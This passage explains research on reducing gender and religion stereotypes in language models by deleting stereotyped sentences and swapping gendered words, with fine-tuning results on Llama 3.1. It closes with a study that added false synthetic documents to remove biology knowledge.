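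Görge and colleagues tried both methods together on a collection of 50 million tokens. They deleted 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences, about 2.6% of all sentences with gendered words. They also used counterfactual augmentation, which here meant replacing sentences with versions that changed male words to female ones, so that "The engineer said he would review the code" became "The engineer said she would review the code".

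A simple version of the method swapped words at random, while a more careful one used a language model to choose the words and check the results. The careful version reduced the share of gendered words that were male from 72% to 58%. The simple version changed so many sentences that it seems to have overshot, leaving about 62% of the gendered words female.

A human reviewer found that the careful version handled 77% of the gender sentences correctly, compared with 40% for the simple version. For religion, the figures were 46% and 6%. Writers usually mention a religion because it matters to the subject, so changing it often makes the sentence false.

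The researchers then fine-tuned three language models on the edited gender text. They also fine-tuned each model on the original text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 64.1% on CrowS-Pairs before fine-tuning. Its score fell to 62.5% with the carefully edited text, but to 60.3% with the original text. Without this comparison, the improvement would have been credited to the editing, although fine-tuning alone can produce it. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning also fell from 60% to about 54% in all fine-tuned versions of this model.

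The editing did have an effect in a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …" for ten jobs associated with women and ten associated with men. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1's gendered words that were female.

| Training text | Jobs associated with women | Jobs associated with men |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71% | 21% |
| Original text | 60% | 20% |
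| Simple swaps | 85% | 64% |
| Careful swaps | 74% | 47% |

With careful swaps, the completions for jobs associated with men were split almost evenly between men and women. But the swaps only replaced men with women, so they added no examples of male nurses, and the stereotype about jobs associated with women remained. The shift in completions probably came from the swaps rather than the deletions, though the experiment did not test them separately.

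Görge and colleagues suggest that deleting stereotypes from a small fine-tuning dataset may not be enough, because a model that learned them in pretraining also needs examples that contradict them. A deleted sentence produces no error that would train the model to change its prediction.

Adding contrary text can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of documents about the biology they wanted to remove, and added these to the final stage of training. This did not clearly reduce the models' knowledge more than filtering alone did, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's style and vocabulary to guess better on the test, without giving them a consistent set of false beliefs.
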